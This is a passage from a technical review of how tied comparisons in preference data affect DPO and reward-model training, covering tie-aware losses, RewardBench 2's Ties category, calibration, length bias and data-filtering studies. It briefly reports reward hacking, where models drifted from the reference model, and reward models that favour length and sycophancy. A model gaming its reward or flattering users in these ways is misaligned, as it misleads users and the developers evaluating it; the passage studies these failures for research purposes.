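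| Task and score before DPO | Clear pairs only | Ties added, ordinary DPO | Ties added, Rao-Kupper | Ties added, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, BLEURT (61.6) | 67.1 at 29 | 66.6 at 18 | 67.1 at 12 | 67.1 at 13 |
| French to English, BLEURT (74.8) | 76.5 at 11 | 76.4 at 8.5 | 76.6 at 13 | 76.6 at 10 |
| Summaries, wins against human ones (37.5%) | 71.5% at 57 | 69.5% at 71 | 68.0% at 12 | 71.5% at 54 |

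The team concluded that adding ties to ordinary DPO harms performance, which supports the usual practice of deleting them. Across most values of β, the model trained only on clear pairs did better at a given divergence. At the best settings, however, adding ties lowered scores only slightly, by half a BLEURT point for Chinese, a tenth of a point for French and two percentage points for summaries.

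With the tie-aware losses, ties did little or no harm, and for Chinese the models reached the same score at less than half the divergence. The team's explanation is that an ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds by e^(d/β), where d is the true margin. For a tie, d is zero, so the multiplier is 1 and training on the tie teaches the model to keep the reference model's odds. Half of the translation pairs were ties. The effect was weaker for summaries, where ties were a smaller share.

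A smaller divergence is useful because drifting far from the reference model is often a sign of reward hacking, as it was here. On summaries, the Rao-Kupper model won 68.0% of comparisons at a divergence of 12, while the model trained only on clear pairs won 63.7% at a divergence of 10. But each win rate comes from 256 summaries and a single training run, so the gap could be due to chance.

The French results are less favourable to the tie-aware losses than the BLEURT scores suggest. BLEURT was also used to choose the training pairs, so a model could improve on it without translating better. Models trained only on clear pairs and models trained with ordinary DPO on all pairs both reached a best score of 86.5 on COMET, which was not used to choose the pairs. The best COMET score was 86.3 for Davidson and 86.1 for Rao-Kupper. The Rao-Kupper model with the highest BLEURT score produced translations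 20% longer than the references, and its BLEU score was 31.4, compared with 38.9 for a model trained only on clear pairs. For Chinese, COMET agreed more closely with BLEURT, with best scores of 81.3 for clear pairs only and 81.1 for both tie-aware losses.

### Whether people would have called these pairs ties

The tied pairs were selected using BLEURT scores or a DPO model's own margins, without anyone judging them to be equal. Two translations can have the same BLEURT score for different reasons, such as an omission in one and a mistranslation in the other. A reader might still strongly prefer one, and a large margin would then be correct.

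*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared translation metrics, including BLEURT, with the verdicts of professional translators, who had marked the errors in each translation. For English to German, 53% of pairs were ties, mostly because neither translation had any errors. The study counted two translations as tied on a metric if their scores differed by less than a threshold. Even with the threshold that suited it best, BLEURT matched the human verdict of better, worse or equal in only 56.8% of pairs, compared with 53.4% for a metric that called every pair a tie. BLEURT is probably more reliable for the clear pairs that Chen and colleagues built, since those are the best and worst of 32 translations, but its scores are weak evidence that people would see their tied pairs as equal.

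Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human-labeled ties as a limitation and say that no substantial preference dataset included them at the time. That overstates the problem, since WebGPT's comparisons and the public Arena votes both included ties. Repeating the experiment with human ties would show whether a model trained on clear pairs is just as overconfident about responses that people find equal.

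### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Most tests of reward models use pairs with a known winner. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, counts a reward model as correct if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The result depends only on the sign of the margin, and the benchmark includes no pairs of equal responses.

The translation results show how testing only on clear pairs can mislead. On those pairs, the model trained without ties scores highest, recognising 87% of them against 75% for the Rao-Kupper model. When tied pairs are included, the Rao-Kupper model leads by 73% to 60%.

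Deutsch and colleagues found the same flaw in the statistics that researchers had used for years to evaluate translation metrics, several of which ignored pairs that people had scored equally. One of their examples has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric A scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and metric B scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Six translations form 15 pairs, of which people scored six as ties:

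| Pairs counted | Metric A correct | Metric B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 9 pairs with a human winner | 8 (89%) | 9 (100%) |
| All 15 pairs, including ties | 14 (93%) | 9 (60%) |

Metric B gets a perfect score if ties are left out, even though it ranks four translations that people judged equal. Deutsch and colleagues proposed counting all pairs and giving metrics credit for correctly predicting ties.

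That rule would penalize metrics that output decimals, because two such scores are almost never identical. COMET-22 tied in between 0.1% and 1.3% of pairs, depending on the languages, while human verdicts tied in 42% to 53%. The researchers therefore introduced the threshold, in a procedure they call tie calibration. The same procedure would work for reward margins, but the right threshold depends on the data. When the researchers applied a BLEURT threshold chosen on 2021 translations to those from 2022, accuracy for English to German changed by only about 2%. For Chinese to English the threshold did not transfer, probably because ties had risen from 23% of pairs to 41%. A developer who sets a tie threshold on data from an early chatbot may therefore need to reset it once the responses improve and ties become more common.

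### RewardBench 2 and questions with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six categories. One category, Ties, consists of 102 questions with several equally correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. The researchers wrote the questions with help from AI models and checked the answers by hand.

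The score for a question combines two criteria, with weights that the paper does not state. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Suppose red and green are correct, brown is incorrect, and a reward model gives them 5, 4 and 1 points. The model meets both criteria, because the gap between green and brown is 3 and the gap between red and green is only 1. If red got 9 points, the model would still meet the first criterion but would fail the second, because the gap between red and green would be 5.

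The second criterion matters most in reinforcement learning, where a gap between two correct answers rewards the chatbot for always giving the same one. Malik and colleagues trained with a penalty weight β of 0.05. With that weight, a margin of 0.5 between red and green would multiply the odds of answering "red" by about 22,000 at the theoretical optimum, though real training usually stops well short of that optimum.

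The following scores are from the 2025 paper, and developers have released stronger models since.

| Model | Type | Average of six categories | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Language-model judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | Reward model | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
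| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model | 74.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language-model judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the highest average was well behind the leaders on Ties, so the category does measure something that the others miss.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on chosen and rejected responses, and some did well on Ties. With the same combined training data, the reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, compared with 76.4 for the instruction-tuned version, 87.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 88.3 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. So a reward model trained without tied pairs can score equally correct answers fairly evenly, at least on short factual questions, if it starts from a suitable language model. Training settings also mattered. One model's score fell from 40.3 after one pass through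 the data to 31.1 after three at a high learning rate, but rose from 51.7 to 58.2 at a lower rate. None of these experiments added ties to the training data, so they don't show how much ties would have helped.

A good score on Ties also doesn't guarantee calibration, because the criteria compare the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives red 50 points, green 40 and brown 10 passes, just as it would with scores of 5, 4 and 1. But the 10-point margin between red and green implies a probability of more than 99.99% that red is preferred, even though both answers are equally correct.

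Ties scores correlated relatively weakly with performance in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their practical tasks not testing the skill that Ties measures. Best-of-n performance also doesn't depend on which of several correct answers the reward model picks.

### Calibration studies from 2026

Researchers have studied calibration more in 2026, but mostly on data without ties. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of every Bradley-Terry reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It left out the Ties category because its method assumes exactly one correct answer among four. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped the category for a similar reason when testing AI judges, which left 1,763 of the 1,865 prompts. Both papers therefore omit the only part of the benchmark that tests how models score equal answers.

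Other studies report large improvements in expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a model to predict a probability for each level of quality instead of a single score. On *RewardBench* data, the error fell from 26.7% for the original language model to 10.6% with this method and 5.2% with a further version of the training, while accuracy rose from 70% to 91%.

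*WildReward* (2026) instead converts margins to confidence after training, with a method called Platt scaling:

confidence = σ(a × margin + b)

The researchers chose a and b in the formula σ(a × margin + b) using half of a test set of chosen and rejected responses, then measured calibration on the other half. If a developer's filter had inflated every margin by the same factor, reducing a would correct it. But when two responses have equal scores, the formula gives σ(b), which is 50% only if b is zero, and a test set without ties does little to keep b at zero.

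Rescaling also can't help when margins on equal responses are as large as those on clear pairs, as they were for the translation model trained without ties at β = 0.1. If a were small enough to bring that model's preferences on ties close to 50%, it would also bring most of its correct preferences on clear pairs close to 50%. Fixing this requires changing which pairs get larger margins, as the tie-aware losses did.

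### Decimal scores and whole-number ratings

Whether a model gives two responses equal scores depends partly on its output format. Decimal scores almost never coincide, as the COMET-22 results show, but judges that use only a few distinct scores often produce ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that a GPT-4-based translation judge tied in 47% to 70% of pairs, and Malik and colleagues noticed that AI judges rating answers from 1 to 10 tended to give several of them the same rating. Neither format reliably measures how often responses are equal, because decimal scores separate responses that nobody could tell apart and coarse scales merge responses that a careful reader could rank. HelpSteer2 annotators, for example, ranked many pairs that they had rated equally helpful.

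How a benchmark scores predicted ties can determine which kind of model looks better. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of research ideas and gave half a point for rating both ideas equally. *TIGER* (2026), which also studies research ideas, counts a predicted tie as wrong. A judge that gives equal ratings in half of the pairs and picks the right winner in 80% of the rest would score 65% under the first rule and 40% under the second. If it broke its ties by flipping a coin, it could expect 65% under both, so the second rule rewards guessing. Every pair in both tests has a definite winner, so neither rule can reward a judge for correctly calling two ideas equal.

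## How missing ties let models rely on irrelevant features

Two equally good answers usually still differ in something, such as length, tone or formatting. A tie between them is evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Deleting ties removes this evidence, and a model trained on the remaining pairs may learn to reward spurious features. These are properties, most famously length, that correlate with quality in the training data but don't make a response better.

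### A reward with two features

Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features, quality in points and length in hundreds of words:

r = a × quality + b × length

If readers care only about quality, b should be zero. Write q for the winner's lead in quality and w for its lead in length, so that the reward margin is d = aq + bw. One training step on the pair changes the weights in proportion to

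change in a = (1 − σ(d)) × q

change in b = (1 − σ(d)) × w

Suppose the winner in a clear pair is one point better in quality and 100 words longer. If the weights on quality and length both start at zero, a training step raises each by 0.5. If both have reached 1, the margin is 2 and the step still raises each by 0.12. The two weights rise equally because the pair gives no evidence of whether the winner was preferred for its quality or its length. Pairs in which the better answer is shorter lower the length weight, but these are a minority if better answers are usually longer.

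Now take a tie between two equally good answers, one of them 200 words longer, again with both weights at 1. The margin is 2 in favour of the longer answer. The developer can add the pair to the training data twice, once with each answer as the winner:

| Label | Change in quality weight | Change in length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 0 | +0.24 |
| Shorter answer wins | 0 | −1.76 |
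| Average | 0 | −0.76 |

A label that contradicts the model's prediction changes the model's weights much more than one that agrees with it, so the two opposite labels don't cancel out. The answers don't differ in quality, so the weight on quality doesn't change. A soft label of 50%, or a winner picked by coin flip, has the same effect on average.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive the general formula for DPO. Apart from a constant factor, the average change in the length weight is −½ tanh(d/2) × w, where d is the longer answer's margin and w is its lead in length. The change is zero when the model scores both answers equally (d = 0), so training on ties reduces the length weight to zero and no further.

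### Why length can gain weight even if every verdict is correct

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified version of DPO, correct verdicts without ties generally don't remove the weight on length, however many there are. The paper identifies two ways a spurious feature gains weight. In "mean spurious bias", winners have more of the feature on average. In "correlation leakage", differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality, so some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on the feature.

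With two features and β = 1, their solution for the length weight is

b = 2 (Q × m_w − C × m_q) / (Q × W − C²)

where m_q and m_w are the winners' average leads in quality and length, Q and W are the averages of q² and w², and C is the average of q × w.

For example, suppose the better answer always wins. It leads in quality by one point in half of the pairs and by three points in the other half. Regardless of the lead, it is 100 words longer in 80% of pairs and 100 words shorter in 20%. The formula gives a length weight of 0.34, and the matching formula for quality gives 0.72. Length gains weight because the longer answer wins most of the pairs with a one-point lead, so length helps the model be more confident about them. Adding a million more pairs of the same kind would not change the averages, so the weights would stay the same.

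The two routes can also work against each other. The leakage term in the formula has a minus sign, so the length weight is positive only if winners are longer than their lead in quality would predict. Here the predicted average is 48 words and the actual average is 60.

The two routes cancel exactly in one important case. Suppose judges look only at quality and follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they sometimes pick the worse answer when the two are close, and the reward model can measure quality perfectly. Then the weights that reproduce the judges' choices have no spurious component (b = 0), and training on unlimited data would recover them. The same would be true after deleting ties if the judges followed Davidson's model. Such exceptions are consistent with the theorem, under which spurious weights are only "generically" nonzero.

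So missing ties matter most when the data departs from this ideal. Judges may favour long answers, or length may indicate something about quality that the model can't easily detect from the text. The second case is probably common, since counting words is much easier than checking a proof.

### What adding ties does in theory

Moya and colleagues then prove that adding ties shrinks the spurious weights. In their setup, the two responses in a tie match in quality but differ in spurious features, and a coin flip decides which one counts as the winner. If t is the share of ties in the training data, and the spurious features vary equally in all directions, then

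(weight with ties) / (weight without) ≤ (1 − t)λ / ((1 − t)λ + tσ²)

where λ and σ² are the average squared differences in a spurious feature among clear pairs and ties respectively. The reduction is therefore larger if there are more ties or if the tied responses differ more. If σ² is five times λ, the limit is 0.64 with 10% ties, 0.32 with 30% and 0.17 with 50%. In simulations with linear models, the measured reductions matched the formula.

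If 30% of the training pairs in the two-feature example are ties between equally good answers that differ by 200 words, the length weight falls from 0.34 to 0.10 and the quality weight rises from 0.72 to 0.78. A model without the length feature would have a quality weight of 0.80. Including ties therefore shifts some of the effect attributed to length back to quality, rather than shrinking both weights.

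The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, which means that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training can change the weights but not the features. Real language models can also change how they represent a response.
- Margins stay well below 1, so that the logistic curve is nearly straight. The two-feature example breaks this rule, with margins of up to 2.5. With the exact loss and unlimited training, its quality weight would grow forever and its length weight would settle near 0.69. Adding the ties would still drive the length weight towards zero.
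- A stability condition holds, under which mixing in ties must not strengthen the combined pull of the two routes towards spurious features.

The stability condition always holds if there is only one spurious feature, but it can fail if there are several. For example, if longer answers also tend to have more headings, ties that differ only in length could shift weight from length to headings. *Selective Tie Learning* confirms that an individual tie can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. In its simulations, a formula based on each tie's margin and direction predicted with 99.8% accuracy whether the tie would increase or reduce that reliance.

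### Experiments with constructed ties

Moya and colleagues also tested small neural networks, which don't meet the assumptions. A fixed random network mixed the quality and spurious features, so the model had no direct access to either. They then reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality and measured how often the model still picked the better option. Accuracy stayed near 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 clear pairs. With 25% ties, accuracy reached about 70% on the larger training sets.

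The settings partly explain why more data didn't help. The quality features had much more random noise than the strongest spurious feature, so the spurious feature appears to have predicted quality more accurately during training. With 25% ties, accuracy was still about 45 percentage points higher when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it, down from about 70 points without ties.

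In the language-model experiment, the prompt described two invented hotels and asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which was better for the user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Seven other details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, did not affect the right answer but correlated almost perfectly with it in training.

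The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 clear pairs, either alone or together with ties between hotels of nearly equal value. In "informative" ties, a randomly chosen hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In "non-informative" ties, these details followed the small difference in value, as they did in the clear pairs.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
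|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| 30% non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Ties made the model much more robust, with almost no loss of performance on the original task. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy on reversed correlations from 64% to 75.5%. The models trained with 30% ties were also trained on about 2,100 more examples than the model without ties, but the extra data probably doesn't explain their gain, because informative ties helped more than the same number of non-informative ones.

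The 74% should probably be slightly higher, because the paper also reports the model's accuracy on each of the two options, 74.5% and 77.8%, and the overall figure should lie between them. The model trained on informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A model that ignored the irrelevant details would score about the same on all three tests if they were equally hard, so this model may still have used those details in some way.

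*Selective Tie Learning* added a test with real text. It used pairs with exactly one safe response from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and treated the safe response as the winner. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each response, usually giving the safe one more. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy of itself without the diamonds. Adding 2,000 ties to 5,000 pairs with a winner raised accuracy from 71% to 84% on test pairs where the number of diamonds was unrelated to safety. On test pairs where the number of diamonds was still correlated with safety, accuracy fell from 96% to 93%.

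That fall is unsurprising, because a spurious feature helps predict winners in data with the same correlation. A developer who tests only on held-out pairs from the training source could therefore conclude that ties harm a model when they have made it more robust.

The paper also found that some ties improve accuracy far more than others. In a new version of the hotel task, adding 500 randomly chosen ties gave 75% accuracy on reversed correlations. Accuracy rose to 92% when the 500 ties added were instead those with the largest margins under a model trained on clear pairs. This fits the gradient formula, in which ties with small margins have little effect.

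### How far this applies to the ties that developers discard

The researchers in these experiments built the ties, so they knew the two options were equal or nearly equal in value. A judge's tie is less certain evidence of equal value, since it can also mean that both answers were bad, that judges disagreed or that the judge wasn't paying attention.

A tie between two equally useless answers corrects the length weight just as well as a tie between two excellent ones. But when the tied answers differ in quality, training also pushes the quality weight down.

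The two-feature example shows how much this matters. In each row with ties, 30% of the pairs are labelled as ties, the two answers in each pair differ by 200 words, and when one answer is better, it is the longer one half of the time.

| Training data | Quality weight | Length weight | Length weight ÷ quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Ties between equally good answers | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
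| "Ties" that differ by one point | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| "Ties" that differ by three points | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Moderately inaccurate ties still help a lot, but very inaccurate ones make the model rely more on length, relative to quality, than it would without ties. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties worked well in a simulation where the average squared difference in spurious features was 50 times that in quality. They don't establish how much mismatch the method can tolerate, and the ratio could be much lower in a typical set of discarded ties.

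Bias in the judge is harder to deal with than carelessness. Suppose a judge unconsciously treats 200 extra words as worth one point of quality. This judge will call a tie between a short answer and one that is a point worse but 200 words longer. Training on that tie teaches the model to make the same trade between length and quality, so it learns the judge's bias. Ties from a careful judge can correct a model's reliance on features that mislead a hasty judge, but not on features that mislead both.

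Choosing the ties with the largest margins could also backfire on natural data. In the experiments, a model's strong preference between two tied answers could only come from a spurious feature, but in natural data it may instead reflect a real difference that the judge missed.

Some discarded ties are clearly useful. For example, if a developer labelled the UltraFeedback pair about Ninette de Valois in both directions, the model would learn that the added confidence line doesn't matter.

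### Objections and alternatives

Training on ties can weaken the correlation between length and quality in the training data, so that the model relies less on length. One objection is that this result is unsurprising, since the method changes the dataset. But the change is unusually easy to make because the developer doesn't have to identify or measure the spurious features. Ties that differ in many ways at once can reduce the weights on many spurious features, including ones nobody had thought of.

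A developer who can find nearly equal pairs could instead ask judges which answer is slightly better and train on that. But these labels carry less information about quality as the gap shrinks, and spurious features are most likely to sway judges when the answers are close. Suppose judges pick the longer answer in 60% of equally good pairs that differ by 200 words. The loss on these pairs is lowest at a margin of 0.41, which means a length weight of 0.20 per 100 words instead of zero. Finding the slightly better answer also takes more work than recognising that two answers are about equal.

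Developers can also collect pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Each pair lowers the length weight more than a tie does, and the model also learns about quality from it. But the developer has to know in advance that length is the problem, and too many of these pairs would make the model prefer short answers. Ties don't carry that second risk, because they stop having an effect once the length weight reaches zero.

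The most serious practical objection is that true ties are expensive to find. But the near-tie experiments show that the two answers don't have to be exactly equal, and developers who offer a tie option already have candidates. They could also have a language model change an answer's style without changing its quality, then ask people to check the result.

Researchers have tried several ways of constructing ties for reward models. RRM, a method from 2025, takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them as tied for the current one, since neither answers it. This requires no knowledge of the spurious features, but *Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theory doesn't cover such pairs, because the two responses generally differ in content as well as style. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that using RRM's ties in Bradley-Terry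 training "required a non-trivial modification". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds a separate loss term for constructed ties, equivalent to a 50% soft label, to keep their margins near zero. (The printed formula has a stray minus sign that would push the margins apart, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

### Shortcuts in reward models trained on filtered data

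Reward models trained on real data without ties rely on spurious features. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) trained reward models on eight datasets from the RLHFlow mixture, which excludes ties. They compared the rewards with features of the responses in RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style as well as substance. The rewards from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 3.1 8B correlated strongly with length, and less strongly with tone and with sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user).

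This doesn't show that the missing ties were the cause. The model could have learned to favour length because the preferred responses in the same datasets were longer, and Ye and colleagues didn't train a second model with the ties restored. They also removed nearly all of the correlation without using ties, by penalising the model during training when its rewards tracked particular features, which they had to name in advance. The penalty didn't solve the whole problem, because their model was right on only 46.9% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. That is below chance and almost the same as the 46.6% for a leading reward model trained without the penalty.

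Moya and colleagues compared training with and without ties, but they constructed the ties themselves instead of using ones a dataset builder had discarded. The translation experiments by Chen and colleagues are slightly closer to that case because their tied pairs were ordinary model outputs, but their evidence about length is mixed. Both a model trained only on clear pairs and one trained with ties wrote overlong translations.

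A direct test would use a dataset with recorded human ties, such as WebGPT's comparisons. Researchers would train one reward model on only the clear pairs and another on the same number of pairs, with ties replacing some of the clear ones. They would then pad answers with harmless extra words and measure how much each model's rewards changed.

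## Whether dropping ties trains better models

Deleting ties can inflate reward margins and make a model rely more on features such as length, but a developer might accept both if the resulting chatbot is better. Researchers who tested this have reached different conclusions, partly because they handled the tied pairs differently.

### What each treatment does to a tied pair

Suppose a reward model has a margin of 2 between two responses that a judge called equal. The table shows how strongly each way of handling the pair affects that margin.

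| Treatment of the tie | Effect on a margin of 2 |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 0 |
| 50% soft label | 0.38 towards zero |
| Davidson loss, ν = 1 | 0.23 towards zero |
| Rao-Kupper loss, ν = 3 | 0.67 towards zero |
| Arbitrary winner that agrees with the margin | 0.12 away from zero |
| Arbitrary winner that disagrees with the margin | 0.88 towards zero |

If a coin flip picks the winner of each tied pair, the average pull at a margin of 2 is 0.38, the same as with a soft label. But the winners in real datasets may not be random. If the named winner is the response the model already favours in 80% of tied pairs, the average pull at that margin falls to 0.08, and it disappears at a margin of 1.4.

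Reducing the margin towards zero only helps if the two responses are equally good. If the response the model favours is better and the annotator marked the wrong one, training on the wrong label reduces the margin by 0.88 and training on a 50% label reduces it by 0.38, and both make the model worse. Deleting the pair avoids this damage, and reversing the label correctly increases the margin by 0.12. Much of the evidence for filtering comes from studies that removed wrong labels and close pairs together, so a benefit from filtering may come mostly from removing wrong labels rather than ties.

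### Reversed labels do more harm than near-equal pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten margins for each pair. A positive average means the models, on average, scored the annotator's chosen response higher than the other. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

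The team then sorted the pairs by average margin, split them into ten equal groups and trained a reward model on each group alone. The models trained on the two lowest groups, which had negative averages, did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Those trained on the next two, with averages around zero, were right about half the time. The other six groups produced useful models, although the group with the strongest preferences did not produce the best one.

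On held-out pairs, GPT-4's agreement with the annotator also rose with the average, from 16.4% on the 500 pairs with the lowest averages to 54.4% on those near zero and 95.6% on the 500 with the highest.

The harm therefore came from labels that were probably wrong. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made those groups useful for training, which could not have happened if the paired responses had been equally good.

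The pairs near zero look more like ties. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask what the user has in mind. A model trained only on such pairs has almost nothing to learn about which response is better, so 50% accuracy is unsurprising. That result doesn't show how these pairs affect training when mixed with clear ones, where they might keep margins from growing too large. The team also trained on progressively larger subsets, starting with the strongest preferences. Accuracy didn't fall with longer training as long as the subset contained no wrongly labelled pairs, which suggests that near-equal pairs do little harm even when one response has to be labelled the winner.

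Anthropic had already deleted ties and the weakest preferences, so the annotator had expressed a real preference in each of these comparisons. People may have been able to tell the responses apart even though ten reward models could not.

### Filtering by the size of the margin

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make a more direct case against close pairs. A dataset with one verdict per pair treats the winner as certain, even if only 60% of annotators would have chosen it. Write p for the share of annotators who would pick the recorded winner and d for the reward margin. The loss on the recorded label then differs from the loss on the true probability by

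(1 − p) × d

Lin and colleagues square this error, average it over the dataset and split the result into one factor that depends on p and another that depends on d. They conclude that the error is smallest when p is high and varies little between pairs, so developers should prefer pairs with large and consistent differences.

But that split requires p and d to be unrelated, and the paper calculates p from d with the Bradley-Terry formula. With p calculated this way, the squared error is zero when the model scores both responses equally (a margin of 0), peaks at 0.078 near a margin of 1.3 and falls to 0.005 at a margin of 4. The error is much larger when the responses are equal but the model gives them a large margin. At a margin of 2 the squared error is 1, and a 50% label would remove it just as well as deleting the pair. So the argument is a good reason not to force a winner on equal responses,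 but it doesn't show that developers should delete those pairs.

Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on all the data, then kept the pairs with the largest margins, regardless of sign. This filter is relevant to ties because it mostly removes pairs that the model finds close. It doesn't target wrong labels, since pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the annotator stay in the dataset.

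The team had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each to check what the margins measured. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest margins, compared with 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest. The labels on the closest pairs were therefore weak evidence of which response was better.

Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and that the benefit extended to DPO. They controlled for the amount of data by comparing filtered data with random subsets of the same size. Their "calibrated accuracy" measure, the average probability that the reward model implies for its test pairs, is less convincing. If a model already ranks most pairs correctly, larger margins can raise this average without making the model right more often, and training on lopsided pairs tends to produce larger margins.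 The team's GPT-4 comparisons of the finished chatbots' answers are better evidence.

### Filtering by the direction of the margin

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, tested a filter that deletes every pair in which an independent reward model scores the rejected response higher, regardless of the margin. They applied it to five public DPO datasets, and in four of these the reward model agreed with the recorded winner in only 70–80% of pairs.

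They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset, with and without the filter. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
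| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose, by a mean of about 0.9 points, even though the filter left less data. This is good evidence for removing pairs that a capable reward model ranks opposite to their labels, but weak evidence for removing ties. If the reward model is equally likely to score either of two equal responses higher, the filter deletes only half of such pairs and keeps the half in which the reward model agrees with the label.

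Removing pairs where a reward model disagrees with the label could be worse than keeping every pair. For example, Djuhera and colleagues found coding pairs in which both programs did the same thing and the chosen one only had more commentary. If the reward model scores commentary highly, the filter keeps these pairs and removes similar ones in which the plainer program won. The program with more commentary then wins more often in the remaining data than in the original.

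The filter also did poorly when it was the only criterion for selecting pairs from all five datasets combined. Llama scored 51.74 and Qwen 57.77 after training on the resulting mixture, compared with 53.96 and 59.56 after training on unfiltered TuluDPO. The mixture worked well only when the team also selected for prompt quality and balanced the types of task. A direction filter can improve a given dataset, but it doesn't make up for a poor mix of prompts.

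### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also avoid close pairs before anyone judges them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a pool of 30 language models to generate candidate responses to each prompt. A reward model estimates each candidate's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system picks two candidates, an AI judge chooses between them, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch.

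The team compared several ways of picking the two candidates. One established method, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible sets of scores from the reward model's predictions and takes the best response in each. Both responses are likely to be good, so they are often close in quality. One of the team's own methods takes the best response from one draw and the worst from another, and a second picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score. These two methods produced better chatbots and reward models than the established ones, and matched or exceeded earlier approaches with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

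This is strong evidence about how to spend a labelling budget. If a developer can afford only one comparison per prompt, a close pair costs as much as a clear one and gives less information about which response is better. But the developer has already paid for a recorded tie, so keeping it doesn't use up a comparison that could have gone to a clearer pair. The judge is also less likely to make mistakes when the gap between responses is large, so more accurate labels may explain part of the benefit of clearer pairs.

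A large gap isn't sufficient either. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a method that always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes the larger model's response is better. It worked well only for DPO, not for training reward models, possibly because a reward model can learn to recognise the small model's style without learning to compare two competent answers.

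Other studies of pair selection give less support to choosing pairs with clear contrasts. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared pairs of dissimilar responses with the same number of random pairs. It found little difference for models with at least a billion parameters, but a 350-million-parameter model often did better with the dissimilar pairs. The study measured similarity of text, not quality, so some of its dissimilar pairs could have been ties. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Lin and colleagues, treating a small reward gap as a sign that a pair is difficult and worth learning from.

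### Soft labels for simulated ties

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Liu, Pan and colleagues argue for keeping tied pairs and labeling them 0.5, as OpenAI did for WebGPT. Their main assumption is that labels are right on average, so if 80% of people prefer response A, the pair's average label should be 0.8. If the only possible labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, an annotator could meet this condition by choosing A 60% of the time and calling a tie 40% of the time.

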